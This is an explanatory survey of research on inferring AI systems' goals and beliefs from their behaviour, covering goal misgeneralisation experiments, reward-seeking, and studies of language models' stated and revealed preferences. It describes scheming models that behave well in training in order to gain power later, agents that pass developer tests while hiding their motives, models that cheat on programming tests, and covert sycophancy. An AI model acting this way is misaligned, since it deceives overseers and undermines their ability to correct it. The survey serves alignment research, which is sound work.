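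Suppose an agent can go straight to a goal for a reward of 1, or reach it through a side room for a reward of 0. Its discount factor is 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.91. The observer could add a reward of 182 for entering the side room and a penalty of 200 for leaving it. At the assumed discount factor these cancel, since 182 − 0.91 × 200 = 0, so the new reward function fits the agent's behaviour as well as the true one. At the agent's real discount factor the detour is worth 182 − 0.90 × 200 = 2, which is more than the direct route, so someone who used this reward function to help the agent would wrongly send it through the side room.

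This is again a worst case. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of the problem, as long as the set still includes the true reward.

They also prove a result about small errors in the observed policy, which is harder to dismiss. If an agent chooses left 50.5% of the time because it very slightly prefers left, an error of one percentage point can make it seem to prefer right. This matters little for one trivial choice. But an agent's reward function may consist mostly of parts that do not affect its choices, in which case normalising the function's size will not remove the problem.

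Experiments are more encouraging than these theorems. According to Skalse and Abate's later review, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong model of human planning can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that improving the model reduces those errors.

### A poker player who may want to lose

An agent can also plan perfectly and still have a false belief. Armstrong's *Poker example*, which Xavier O'Rourke devised, shows how different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same action, even when the agent is rational. Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of Texas hold 'em. Alice has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, which would give him a straight flush. Bob has played confidently and raised. Alice can either call, matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold and give up the money already in the pot.

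Bob could hold any of 990 pairs of cards, so the cards alone make Alice nearly certain to win. She may think he is very unlikely to have such a rare hand, or she may take his confidence as a sign that he has it. She may want the money, but she may also be attracted to Bob and want him to win so that he will be in a good mood later.

| | Alice wants to win money | Alice wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
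| She thinks her hand is better | Call | Fold |
| She thinks Bob's hand is better | Fold | Call |

If she calls, the observer can exclude two of the four combinations, but still doesn't know what she believes or what she wants. Asking her may not help, since people have reasons to hide both their poker strategies and their attractions. Looking at how she played other hands may not help either, because even if she cares mainly about Bob, she might have played hard earlier so that he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent.

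An experimenter could infer Alice's goal more reliably by controlling her beliefs. If Alice sees Bob's cards, knows that hers are better and still folds, she probably wanted Bob to win that hand. This inference relies on a mild normative assumption, which rules out the possibility that she was trying to win and chose the worst possible means.

Looking inside Alice's head would not remove the need for an assumption. Suppose Alice is a program whose code the observer can read. The program calculates a number from Bob's manner and calls if the number is below 0.5. The arithmetic is the same whether the number represents Alice's chance of winning or Bob's. If it is Alice's, the program calls when it expects to lose, so it wants to lose. If it is Bob's, the program wants to win.

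Observing how the number changes with experience would help distinguish these interpretations. Suppose Bob plays confidently and then reveals a weak hand. If the program learns from this, the number should be higher the next time Bob looks confident if it estimates Alice's chance of winning, and lower if it estimates Bob's. The internals can therefore provide evidence that the policy lacks. But the observer has to assume that a belief is a part of the system that experience tends to make more accurate, a definition that isn't in the code.

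In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong argues that people can judge each other's motives because they all use similar mental models of other people. The same ability leads them to see motives in the weather and the stock market. Armstrong therefore considers this ability a product of human evolution, and expects that aliens would misjudge human motives no matter how much they knew about us.

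A commenter disagreed, arguing that aliens could learn what "wants to take a walk" means the way people learn what a doorknob is, from a few clear examples and without any special faculty. Armstrong replied that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas motives are interpretations that people put on agents. The commenter's proposal seems workable for ordinary human motives, even if Armstrong is right about what motives are. But people would label the examples, so the labels would bring in the shared assumptions that observation could not supply. The method would also be less reliable for a system very different from those in the examples.

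### Two world models that recommend opposite treatments

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) isolates the problem of belief by assuming away most of the other problems. It assumes that the observer knows what an AI system is trying to maximise, and that the system always chooses the best action according to its model of the world. The observer has data on what happened after each decision in the training environment, but cannot see the system's world model.

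A system is *grounded* in an environment if its world model correctly predicts the effects of every decision there. A system is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision because no world model that fits the data would make it the best choice.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, to maximise the number of patients who recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure. The patients fall into five equally common groups, which neither the observer nor the AI can tell apart:

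| Group | Blood pressure already at target | Recovers on A | Recovers on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No |

B has a higher recovery rate than A in training, 60% against 40%. Suppose all the patients also take a second drug that brings their blood pressure to the target. Nothing changes for groups 1 and 4, but the data do not show how the other three groups will respond.

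One world model that fits the data implies that groups 3 and 5 will now recover on B and that none of the three will recover on A. Another implies that all three will recover on A and none on B. The two models make identical predictions for training and recommend opposite treatments once patients take the drug:

| Treatment | Recovery in training | With the drug, first world model | With the drug, second world model |
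|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Suppose the first world model is true and the AI prescribes A. Only 20% of patients recover when 80% could have. An observer who judged the AI by its results might conclude that it wanted patients to stay ill, but an AI that had learned the second world model would prescribe A because it wanted them to recover. (A similar doubt arises when an AI system attacks a real computer network that it believes is simulated.)

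### What an observer can still rule out

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when an intervention sets some variable to a known value. In the medical example, this means comparing one treatment's worst case with the other's best case. The observer knows what happens to the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already at the target, but the remaining 60% might all recover or all fail to recover.

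Groups 1 and 4 recover on B, so B's recovery rate with the drug is between 40% and 100%. Only group 4 recovers on A, so A's rate is between 20% and 80%. Because each treatment's worst case is below the other's best case, the observer cannot rule out either treatment. In the AI's world model, B's advantage over A could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points. This range is narrower than the −100 to +100 possible without the data, but still too wide to predict the decision.

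Suppose instead that 90% of patients had target blood pressure in training, and that 80% of all patients on B and 30% of all patients on A both had target blood pressure and recovered. B's worst case would then be 80% and A's best case 40%. A grounded AI that wanted patients to recover would not choose A, whatever the rest of its world model contained. An observer can therefore predict decisions with most confidence when an intervention produces conditions that were already common in training. The theorem also shows that if the condition fails for every pair of decisions, there are world models that fit the data and favour different choices, so no analysis of the same data can predict the choice without further assumptions.

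Bellot and colleagues also allow the AI's predictions about training to be slightly wrong. If the error can be up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, the range for B's advantage widens to between −55 and +88 points.

A more important case is an AI that has learned a proxy for the intended goal. Suppose it maximises health by its own definition, under which at least 90% of the patients who really recover count as healthy. The range is then −64 to +82 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, the range is −100 to +100 again, and past behaviour doesn't help predict the AI's choice. The same is true if the observer and the AI know that something about blood pressure will change, but have no information about how.

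The observer can learn even less from the data about what the AI believes would have happened to the same patients under different circumstances. One example is the share of patients in training who did not recover on B but would have recovered on A. The observer can infer only that the AI's estimate of this share lies between 0 and 40%. Behaviour gives no evidence of whether the AI believes that a patient's outcome would have changed if the patient had belonged to another group, such as another sex. Any data would fit the belief that changing the group would make no difference on average.

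Data from more than one environment can narrow these ranges. If the AI also trained on patients who took the second drug, and was grounded there too, its world model would have to predict how those patients responded to A and to B. The observer could then calculate which treatment the AI would choose.

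## Why trained agents learn goals other than the one rewarded

Training can leave an agent with a goal its designers did not intend, even when they rewarded the right behaviour. This can happen when several goals earn the same reward in every training situation, because the learning process then gets no feedback that favours the intended one. Training can also leave an agent with a false model of the world, so a medical AI that wants its patients to recover may still harm them.

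### Wrong goals, faulty rewards and incompetence

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied the agent, which learned to follow the partner. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner skilfully around the obstacles and received repeated penalties, although it could observe its own rewards.

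This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit in a new situation of a goal that fitted the reward in training but was not the intended one. By contrast, when the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it failed through incompetence, getting stuck near the top of the map. An agent that stands still or moves at random in this game usually scores 0 or 1, whereas the agent with the wrong partner scored well below zero, so greater skill can make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point about agents that plan. Such an agent will make fewer blunders if it predicts the effects of its actions more accurately, but it will also pursue a wrong goal more effectively.

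A faulty reward can produce the same behaviour. If the designers had rewarded the agent for staying close to its partner, it would have scored highly by following the wrong one. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent scores badly by the designers' measure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can occur at once, if designers reward slightly the wrong thing and the agent then learns a substitute for what they rewarded.

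An observer who doesn't know what earned the reward may be unable to tell whether an agent learned a different goal or was rewarded for the unwanted behavior. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to answer any question informatively because its training questions were mostly innocent. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is correct.

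### CoinRun and the place of the coin

The best-known demonstration closely resembles the corridor with a coin at one end. It uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agents received a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin, so the reward matched the intended goal. But during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

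Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomness reduced it further. Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin moved instead of how often. Agents that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later went for coins anywhere in the level. Agents trained without this variation scored almost the same when the researchers made the coin invisible, so they were probably getting coins only by bumping into them.

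This behaviour fitted both "run to the right" and "reach the wall", so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. The training algorithm also gives the agent a "critic", which estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. An observer who looked inside the agent and took these estimates for its goal would therefore have expected it to stop at the wall.

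Remedies other than more reward data may also work. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised to the coin after it first trained with the coin at the right, then kept learning in the altered levels without any information about reward there.

Langosco and colleagues formally defined goal misgeneralisation using Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but its actions are more probable under the agent description than under the device description. In a small grid, a simulated policy that went to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being an agent, while one that wandered randomly until it reached a memorised path had a probability of about 7%.

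Shah and colleagues add that the system must be able to do the intended task, meaning it would do so after a little further training. Neither definition requires the system to represent its goal internally, so a finding of goal misgeneralisation is a claim about which goal fits the behaviour.

### Imperfect substitutes

An agent can learn a substitute goal even when that goal doesn't match the reward perfectly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner wherever they later put the cheese. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on the location until the region was quite large.

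In another game, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so finding keys was the hard part. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them.

Shah and colleagues produced a similar effect by changing only the length of a game. Their agent earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on games of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around, so they concentrated on shields. In games of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters, then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, long enough for the monsters to run out, did not make this mistake.

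Goal misgeneralisation can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten examples in which the model asked a user for two unknown numbers and then evaluated an expression. When given "6 + 2", Gopher asked what 6 was. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn substitute goals when these are easier to learn than the intended one, either because they depend on simpler features or because they provide more frequent feedback. They cite as a precedent the taste for rich food that evolution gave people. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't predict which substitute an agent will learn. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples show that goal misgeneralisation happens but can't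 be used to estimate how often.

### Preferences learned in mazes

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict from an agent's training history what it will pursue. Their agents moved through randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes, which they saw as images. Reaching a goal object, such as a red cross, gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. The objects came in three colours and four shapes, and Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then retrained copies of each agent on eight red or black objects, one object per copy, making 96 more agents, or 108 in all.

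For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent through 100 mazes for every pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any. No agent had ever had to choose between two rewarded objects, so the choices could have been erratic.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and treated the agents as Boltzmann-rational. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Among held-out pairs that weren't near-ties, the scores identified the more popular object 89.7% of the time. This figure covers 298 agents and excludes another 190 that Brown and Young trained with a worthless distractor object in some of the mazes.

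Shape generally influenced the agents' preferences more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But there were exceptions. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, whereas one trained on a red diamond had a strong preference for red things and only a weak one for diamonds. Langosco and colleagues had also found that colour mattered more in a different network. Their agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

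Agents kept preferences from earlier goals. For example, one trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, but the new feature gained less value. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more after the second goal, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two goals could therefore change the agent's preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order for goals with no feature in common.

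### Simulating how preferences form

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, *latent policy gradients*, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten features, four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and a 0 for everything else.
2. Represent what the agent has learned by ten numbers, *w*. The value of an object is *v* = φ · *Sw*, where *S* is a table that governs how quickly each feature gains value and how much learning about one feature affects another.
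3. Convert values into choices. With objects A and B in the maze, the agent reaches A first with probability e^*v*(A) / (e^*v*(A) + e^*v*(B) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulate training by changing *w* in small steps that increase π + τ*h*(π), where π is the probability of reaching the goal. The term *h*(π) measures how random the outcome is, and τ is its weight. It stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect.
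5. For a second stage of training, start with the *w* that the first stage produced.
6. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones, adjust *S*, τ and the starting value of *w*, and repeat.

The last step fits 57 settings, which all 298 agents share. Without a distractor, simulated training stops changing *w* when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, so that value is 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching the goal. Training on a goal φ changes the value of any other object φ′ by

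Δ*v*(φ′) = (1/τ − *v*(φ)) × (φ′ · *K*φ) / (φ · *K*φ)

Here *K* is *S* multiplied by its transpose, and measures how similar the agent treats two features as being. The first bracket is how far the goal's value still has to rise, and the fraction is how much of that rise spills over to φ′. If every value starts at zero and each stage runs to completion, Brown and Young's fitted table implies these values:

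| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

In the third row, the agent already values red when it first meets the red cross, so the value of "cross" needs to rise less. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. Once an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. The value of "diamond" barely falls in the second stage because nothing in that stage penalises it. In the fourth row, the agent meets the cross first and ends up valuing it more than twice as much.

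The method predicts real agents well, though not perfectly. Brown and Young measured the average gap between predicted and observed choices with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. Random guessing scored 0.368 and their method 0.151. The best possible score for any method that adds up the values of separate features was 0.125. The method scored 0.153 on agents it had not been fitted to. On the data used for fitting, it also picked the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% counting only runs that reached one of the two objects.

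A version that used only the last stage of training scored 0.204, so earlier stages clearly matter. A version given both stages but not their order scored 0.153, almost as well as the full method. So order can matter a great deal for a particular pair of goals but explain little of the variation across all the agents.

### From mazes to language models

Developers also train language models in stages, first to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then with reinforcement learning on human ratings or on tasks with checkable answers. The maze study gives some reason to expect that preferences from earlier stages persist, and that an auditor who knows only the last reward will miss part of the explanation for what a model does. It also shows that an agent can have consistent preferences about things it never encountered in training, which makes those preferences worth measuring.

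Brown and Young's results do not support much more than that. They trained each agent only once, with a single algorithm and type of network, and their agents began with random parameters. A language model begins reinforcement learning with concepts learned from an enormous amount of text, including the concept of reward. Its goals also may not be sums of a few features that researchers can list in advance. The saliency of crosses has no obvious equivalent in a model that writes software, and the fitted numbers do not apply to such a model. To use the method on language models, researchers would have to give many of them different training histories and test whether a similarly simple description predicts their choices.

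### Whether agents learn to want reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that very capable agents would probably not end up wanting only reward, although many researchers expected them to. An agent with that goal could do well in every training situation, since training selects for high reward. Turner defines a "reward optimiser" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

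Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens computations such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it, but not thoughts about the button if the robot wasn't having any. Later, the robot may become clever enough to work out that it could get reward by pressing the button itself. But it would also see that this would train it to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish, and a robot that wants to clear up rubbish has reason not to do that.

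Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't show they aim at reward, since evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Training also selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded target is the only red object in every maze, agents that seek red objects earn as much reward as agents that seek reward.

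The agent that followed the wrong partner to the wrong spheres fits Turner's view. It could see its rewards turn negative but kept following, so it had learned to follow rather than to seek reward. However, that agent was fairly simple, and Turner's case is weaker for agents trained on many different tasks. Varying the coin's position stopped "run to the right" from being a good substitute for "get the coin". Likewise, training on a wide range of tasks will eliminate many narrow substitutes for reward, but wanting reward itself would still work in every task. Turner acknowledges that a broad curriculum could strengthen thoughts about reward, and later added that the essay concerned only one family of algorithms, which learn without a model of the environment.

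Turner has also since accepted that language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so there may be thoughts about it to strengthen. But a model that cheats on a programming test does not thereby show that it wants reward. It may simply have learned to make tests pass. (Experiments can try to measure reward-seeking directly.)

### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris combine several of these ideas in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat an AI system as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that affect what it does. A pattern is selected if it gains influence over the system's behaviour. They predict that patterns will tend to survive if they lead to behaviour that gets them selected.

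To work out which patterns these are, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph of causes and effects. For a simplified coding agent, the graph starts with the agent's actions, which affect how many tests its code passes and how highly a separate model rates the code. These two results add up to the reward. The reward determines how much influence the pattern will have once the system is in use, and that influence affects the world afterwards, including how much power the system eventually has.

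The next step is to place a possible motive on the graph and ask whether pursuing it would increase the pattern's influence. Suppose a pattern leads the agent to seek a high reward figure in the log files. If the best way to get one is to pass tests, the learning algorithm will strengthen the pattern. But if the agent can edit the log files without changing the real reward, it may get the high figure without the pattern gaining any influence.

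Three kinds of motive can earn the maximum reward in training. *Fitness-seekers* want something closely tied to being selected, such as reward or influence after training. *Schemers* want something beyond selection, such as power in the distant future, and behave well in training so that they survive to pursue it. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests and getting high scores from the rating model, that together produce the best behaviour in training. Each of these motives need only make sense in the situations that shaped it.

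The motive the developers intended may earn less reward than all of these. Suppose 5 of every 100 training tasks have a faulty test that only incorrect code can pass. An agent that always tries to write correct code can earn at most 95. A reward-seeker, a schemer and a patchwork that includes the habit of satisfying faulty tests can all earn 100. Developers can fix the tests, or tell the agent during training that they want it to satisfy the tests, so that following instructions also earns 100.

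Since the families behave alike in training, their predictions matter only where the situation changes:

| Motive | If developers honestly offer high reward for harmful behaviour | In use after training |
|---|---|---|
| Wants reward | Accepts, even if this leads to retraining | Probably acts as if it might still be in training |
| Wants influence after training | Refuses, to avoid losing its influence | Behaves well enough to remain in use |
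| Wants a distant end | Refuses if accepting would endanger its plans | Tries to gain lasting power |
| Patchwork | Depends on which motives the offer triggers | May act much as in training, or very differently |

The offer in the middle column separates the reward-seeker from the next two only if the agent believes it. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warns that training against bad results on such tests may produce an agent that no longer trusts the offer, or one that wants influence and hides it better. It also distinguishes agents that want reward for a whole episode from agents whose actions each serve only the rewards that follow. When the only reward comes at the end, both kinds behave identically, but the second might find it harder to coordinate a long plan against its developers.

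### Choosing among motives that fit

The graph alone isn't enough to predict which of these motives a system will have. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the prediction to Bayesian inference, with success in training as the evidence and other influences as the prior. Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, because a single goal that applies everywhere could take fewer parameters to represent than a patchwork. Speed favours patchworks, because habits are quicker to run than long chains of reasoning. A schemer's reasons for seeking reward may also fade if they never make a difference in training, leaving an agent that just seeks reward.

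Counting possible goals seems to prove nothing without knowing which ones a neural network is likely to learn, as one reader objected. So schemers aren't necessarily more likely just because there are many more possible distant goals than ways of wanting reward. In the corridor, too, endless reward functions fit, but their number did not make the strange ones likely.

Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect real systems to reach the maximum. Many systems probably finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded, so training never reinforces them. Their model also defines a motive broadly enough to include Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation, which fits any system. The model therefore makes predictions only when someone restricts the motives or supplies a prior, and most of its priors are informal arguments.

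The model leaves out several other influences, as its authors acknowledge. Developers test a system before releasing it and change the training if they dislike the results, which penalises visible reward-seekers but may favour schemers that pass the tests. An agent may misjudge whether it is in training, which is particularly risky for a schemer. Systems that share memories could pass motives to each other after training, and advanced AI might eventually design its successors' motives in detail. Mallen added in a 2026 clarification that the model also omits a system's reflection on its own motives, which might turn out to be their main cause.

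Mallen and Shlegeris also concede that the model will help little if motives depend heavily on the path that training took. If developers catch and penalise an agent for cheating early on, for instance, it might never try a subtler cheat that would have worked. Brown and Young's mazes provide mixed evidence on this. Agents kept goals from the first stage of training even though those goals earned nothing in the second, so the final reward alone was a poor guide. Yet a simple description of both stages predicted most of the agents' choices, and it did almost as well when it left out which stage came first.

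## Stated goals and revealed goals

If researchers can't predict from a model's training what it will pursue, they can ask the model or offer it choices and see what it picks. Economists have tried both methods with people, and have traditionally trusted purchases more than answers. A system's *revealed goal*, as opposed to its stated goal, is the goal that best explains its choices.

### Preferences inferred from purchases

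In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of demand on what people buy, without assumptions about what goes on in their minds. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another costs no more, the purchase reveals a preference for the first.

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and loaves of bread, so that the bundle (1, 2) is one apple and two loaves. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2. On Tuesday the prices are the other way round:

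| Day | Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the rejected bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| Tuesday | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |

On both days the shopper could have bought the rejected bundle and had money left over. Monday's purchase therefore reveals a preference for (1, 2) over the other bundle, and Tuesday's reveals the reverse. No fixed ranking of the bundles can explain both purchases if the shopper always prefers more to less.

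In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to check any finite list of purchases. Let *x*ⱼ be the bundle bought on occasion *j* and *p*ⱼ the prices that day. A stable ranking in which more is better fits the purchases if and only if there are numbers *U*ⱼ (the value of each bundle) and positive numbers λⱼ (the value of extra money) such that, for every pair of occasions,

*U*ᵢ ≤ *U*ⱼ + λⱼ *p*ⱼ · (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)

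For this shopper, the two conditions are *U*₁ ≤ *U*₂ − λ₂ and *U*₂ ≤ *U*₁ − λ₁. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible. Afriat also proposed a way to measure how serious such a contradiction is. Each rejected bundle cost 80% of what the shopper spent, so the purchases could still come from stable preferences if the shopper wastes up to a fifth of the budget.

Now suppose the shopper had bought the cheaper bundle each day, paying 4 when the other cost 5, so that the purchases no longer conflict. The conditions become *U*₁ ≤ *U*₂ + λ₂ and *U*₂ ≤ *U*₁ + λ₁, and suitable numbers exist whichever bundle the shopper prefers. Consistent purchases can fit different preferences, just as a consistent walk along a corridor fitted several reward functions.

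### Motives and mistakes

The economist Amartya Sen objected that choices alone do not reveal motives. In one of his examples, a guest leaves the last apple in a bowl but takes one when there are two. The guest wants an apple both times but does not want to be the person who takes the last one. Someone who recorded only the options and the choices would conclude that the guest prefers having an apple to having none, and also the reverse.

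Sen also distinguished sympathy from commitment. One donor gives to famine relief because other people's hunger makes her miserable, and another gives because he thinks he ought to, even though it leaves him worse off. Their donations are identical, but only hers shows what would make the giver happier.

Behavioural economists added that some choices are mistakes. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and are hit by cars coming from the right, although they did not want to be hit. In 2009 Bernheim and Rangel proposed a cautious rule that treats one option as better than another only if people never choose the second when the first is available, regardless of how the choice is presented. An observer using this rule doesn't have to decide which choices are errors, but can't rank two options if the presentation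 changes which one people choose. To dismiss a choice as an error, the observer needs other evidence, such as evidence that the tourist never saw the car.

### What language models say they prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each prompt asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated most prompts ten times, with the outcomes in both orders, and used the answers to fit a value to each outcome.

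More capable models gave more consistent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Coin flips would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. But the models were choosing between hypothetical outcomes, so Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as eliciting stated preferences.

Their most widely discussed result concerned the value of human lives. They fitted a curve, *U* = *a* ln *N* + *b*, to the value a model gave to saving *N* people from each country, then calculated how many people from one country had the same value as a given number from another. If *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for the second, the model values one life in the second about as much as ten in the first, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much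 as ten American lives. The logarithm makes these ratios sensitive to small errors. When *a* is 1, a shift of 0.7 in *b* doubles the ratio.

Critics pointed out that the prompt does not say that choosing one outcome rules out the other. When one critic reworded the prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. Mazeika replied that the new wording implied different states of the world, so the values should differ. He also accepted that the models do not have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates* later applied a similar method to newer models and found only one that was roughly egalitarian across race and sex, but that result does not answer the objection about wording.

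The original paper did test other changes of wording, and GPT-4o's values correlated strongly across seven languages, different option labels, typing errors and several phrasings of the question. But these correlations covered whole lists of outcomes. A model could produce a high correlation by reliably ranking saving a child above receiving a parrot, even if its ranking of nationalities changed with every phrasing. The consistency is real and needs an explanation, but it doesn't justify saying that GPT-4o would trade ten Americans for one Japanese person. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) likewise found that small changes of method can greatly alter the results of surveys of models' cultural values.

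Forcing models to choose creates another problem. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and found that averaging over both orders of the options made the fitted values predict other choices better. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) instead let models say that they had no preference or that it depended.

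Researchers compared 24 models' rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the values the models favoured in 3,000 written dilemmas. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored about 0.2 when it had to choose every time. Its score rose to about 0.7 when it could decline to rank values in the abstract but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could decline in both, many scored near zero or below, because they declined so often that few choices remained to compare. The measured gap between stated and revealed values therefore depends heavily on how researchers treat a model that has no firm preference.

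### Choices that models have to carry out

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the general principles models stated with their decisions in detailed scenarios, and called those decisions revealed preferences. In one case, a model was asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then what it would do if it controlled the trolley. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the second question is as hypothetical as the first.

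In one study, 20 models had to do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could choose to do a given number of items or twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Among tasks with the same length of output, models chose the smaller number of items more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, so they were not simply saving effort. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not want to hear. The size of this effect implies that models would choose such a question only about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar one whose answer was not unwelcome.

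Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", but Sen's objection applies. A model might avoid such questions to keep people happy, out of tact, or because it expects to answer them badly. One way to separate these explanations would be to tell the model that the asker wants a blunt answer.

The models' favourite questions were designed by the researchers to draw out the kind of text models write when told to write anything they like. Nearly every model preferred these to real questions from the website Quora. Wang and colleagues compare this to seeking leisure. However, they also found that models prefer well-written questions, and an AI system wrote the leisure questions while people wrote the others, so some of the preference may be for the writing. More capable models also chose more consistently, but for occupational tasks this trend largely disappeared when the researchers excluded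 models that strongly favoured options in one position on the page.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, made a more direct comparison between a model's choices and its own account of them. Four models decided whether patients had a disease, and could also defer the decision. If *p* is the probability of disease, the expected costs are:

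- diagnosing the disease: (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm
- ruling it out: *p* × the cost of a missed case
- deferring: a fixed cost

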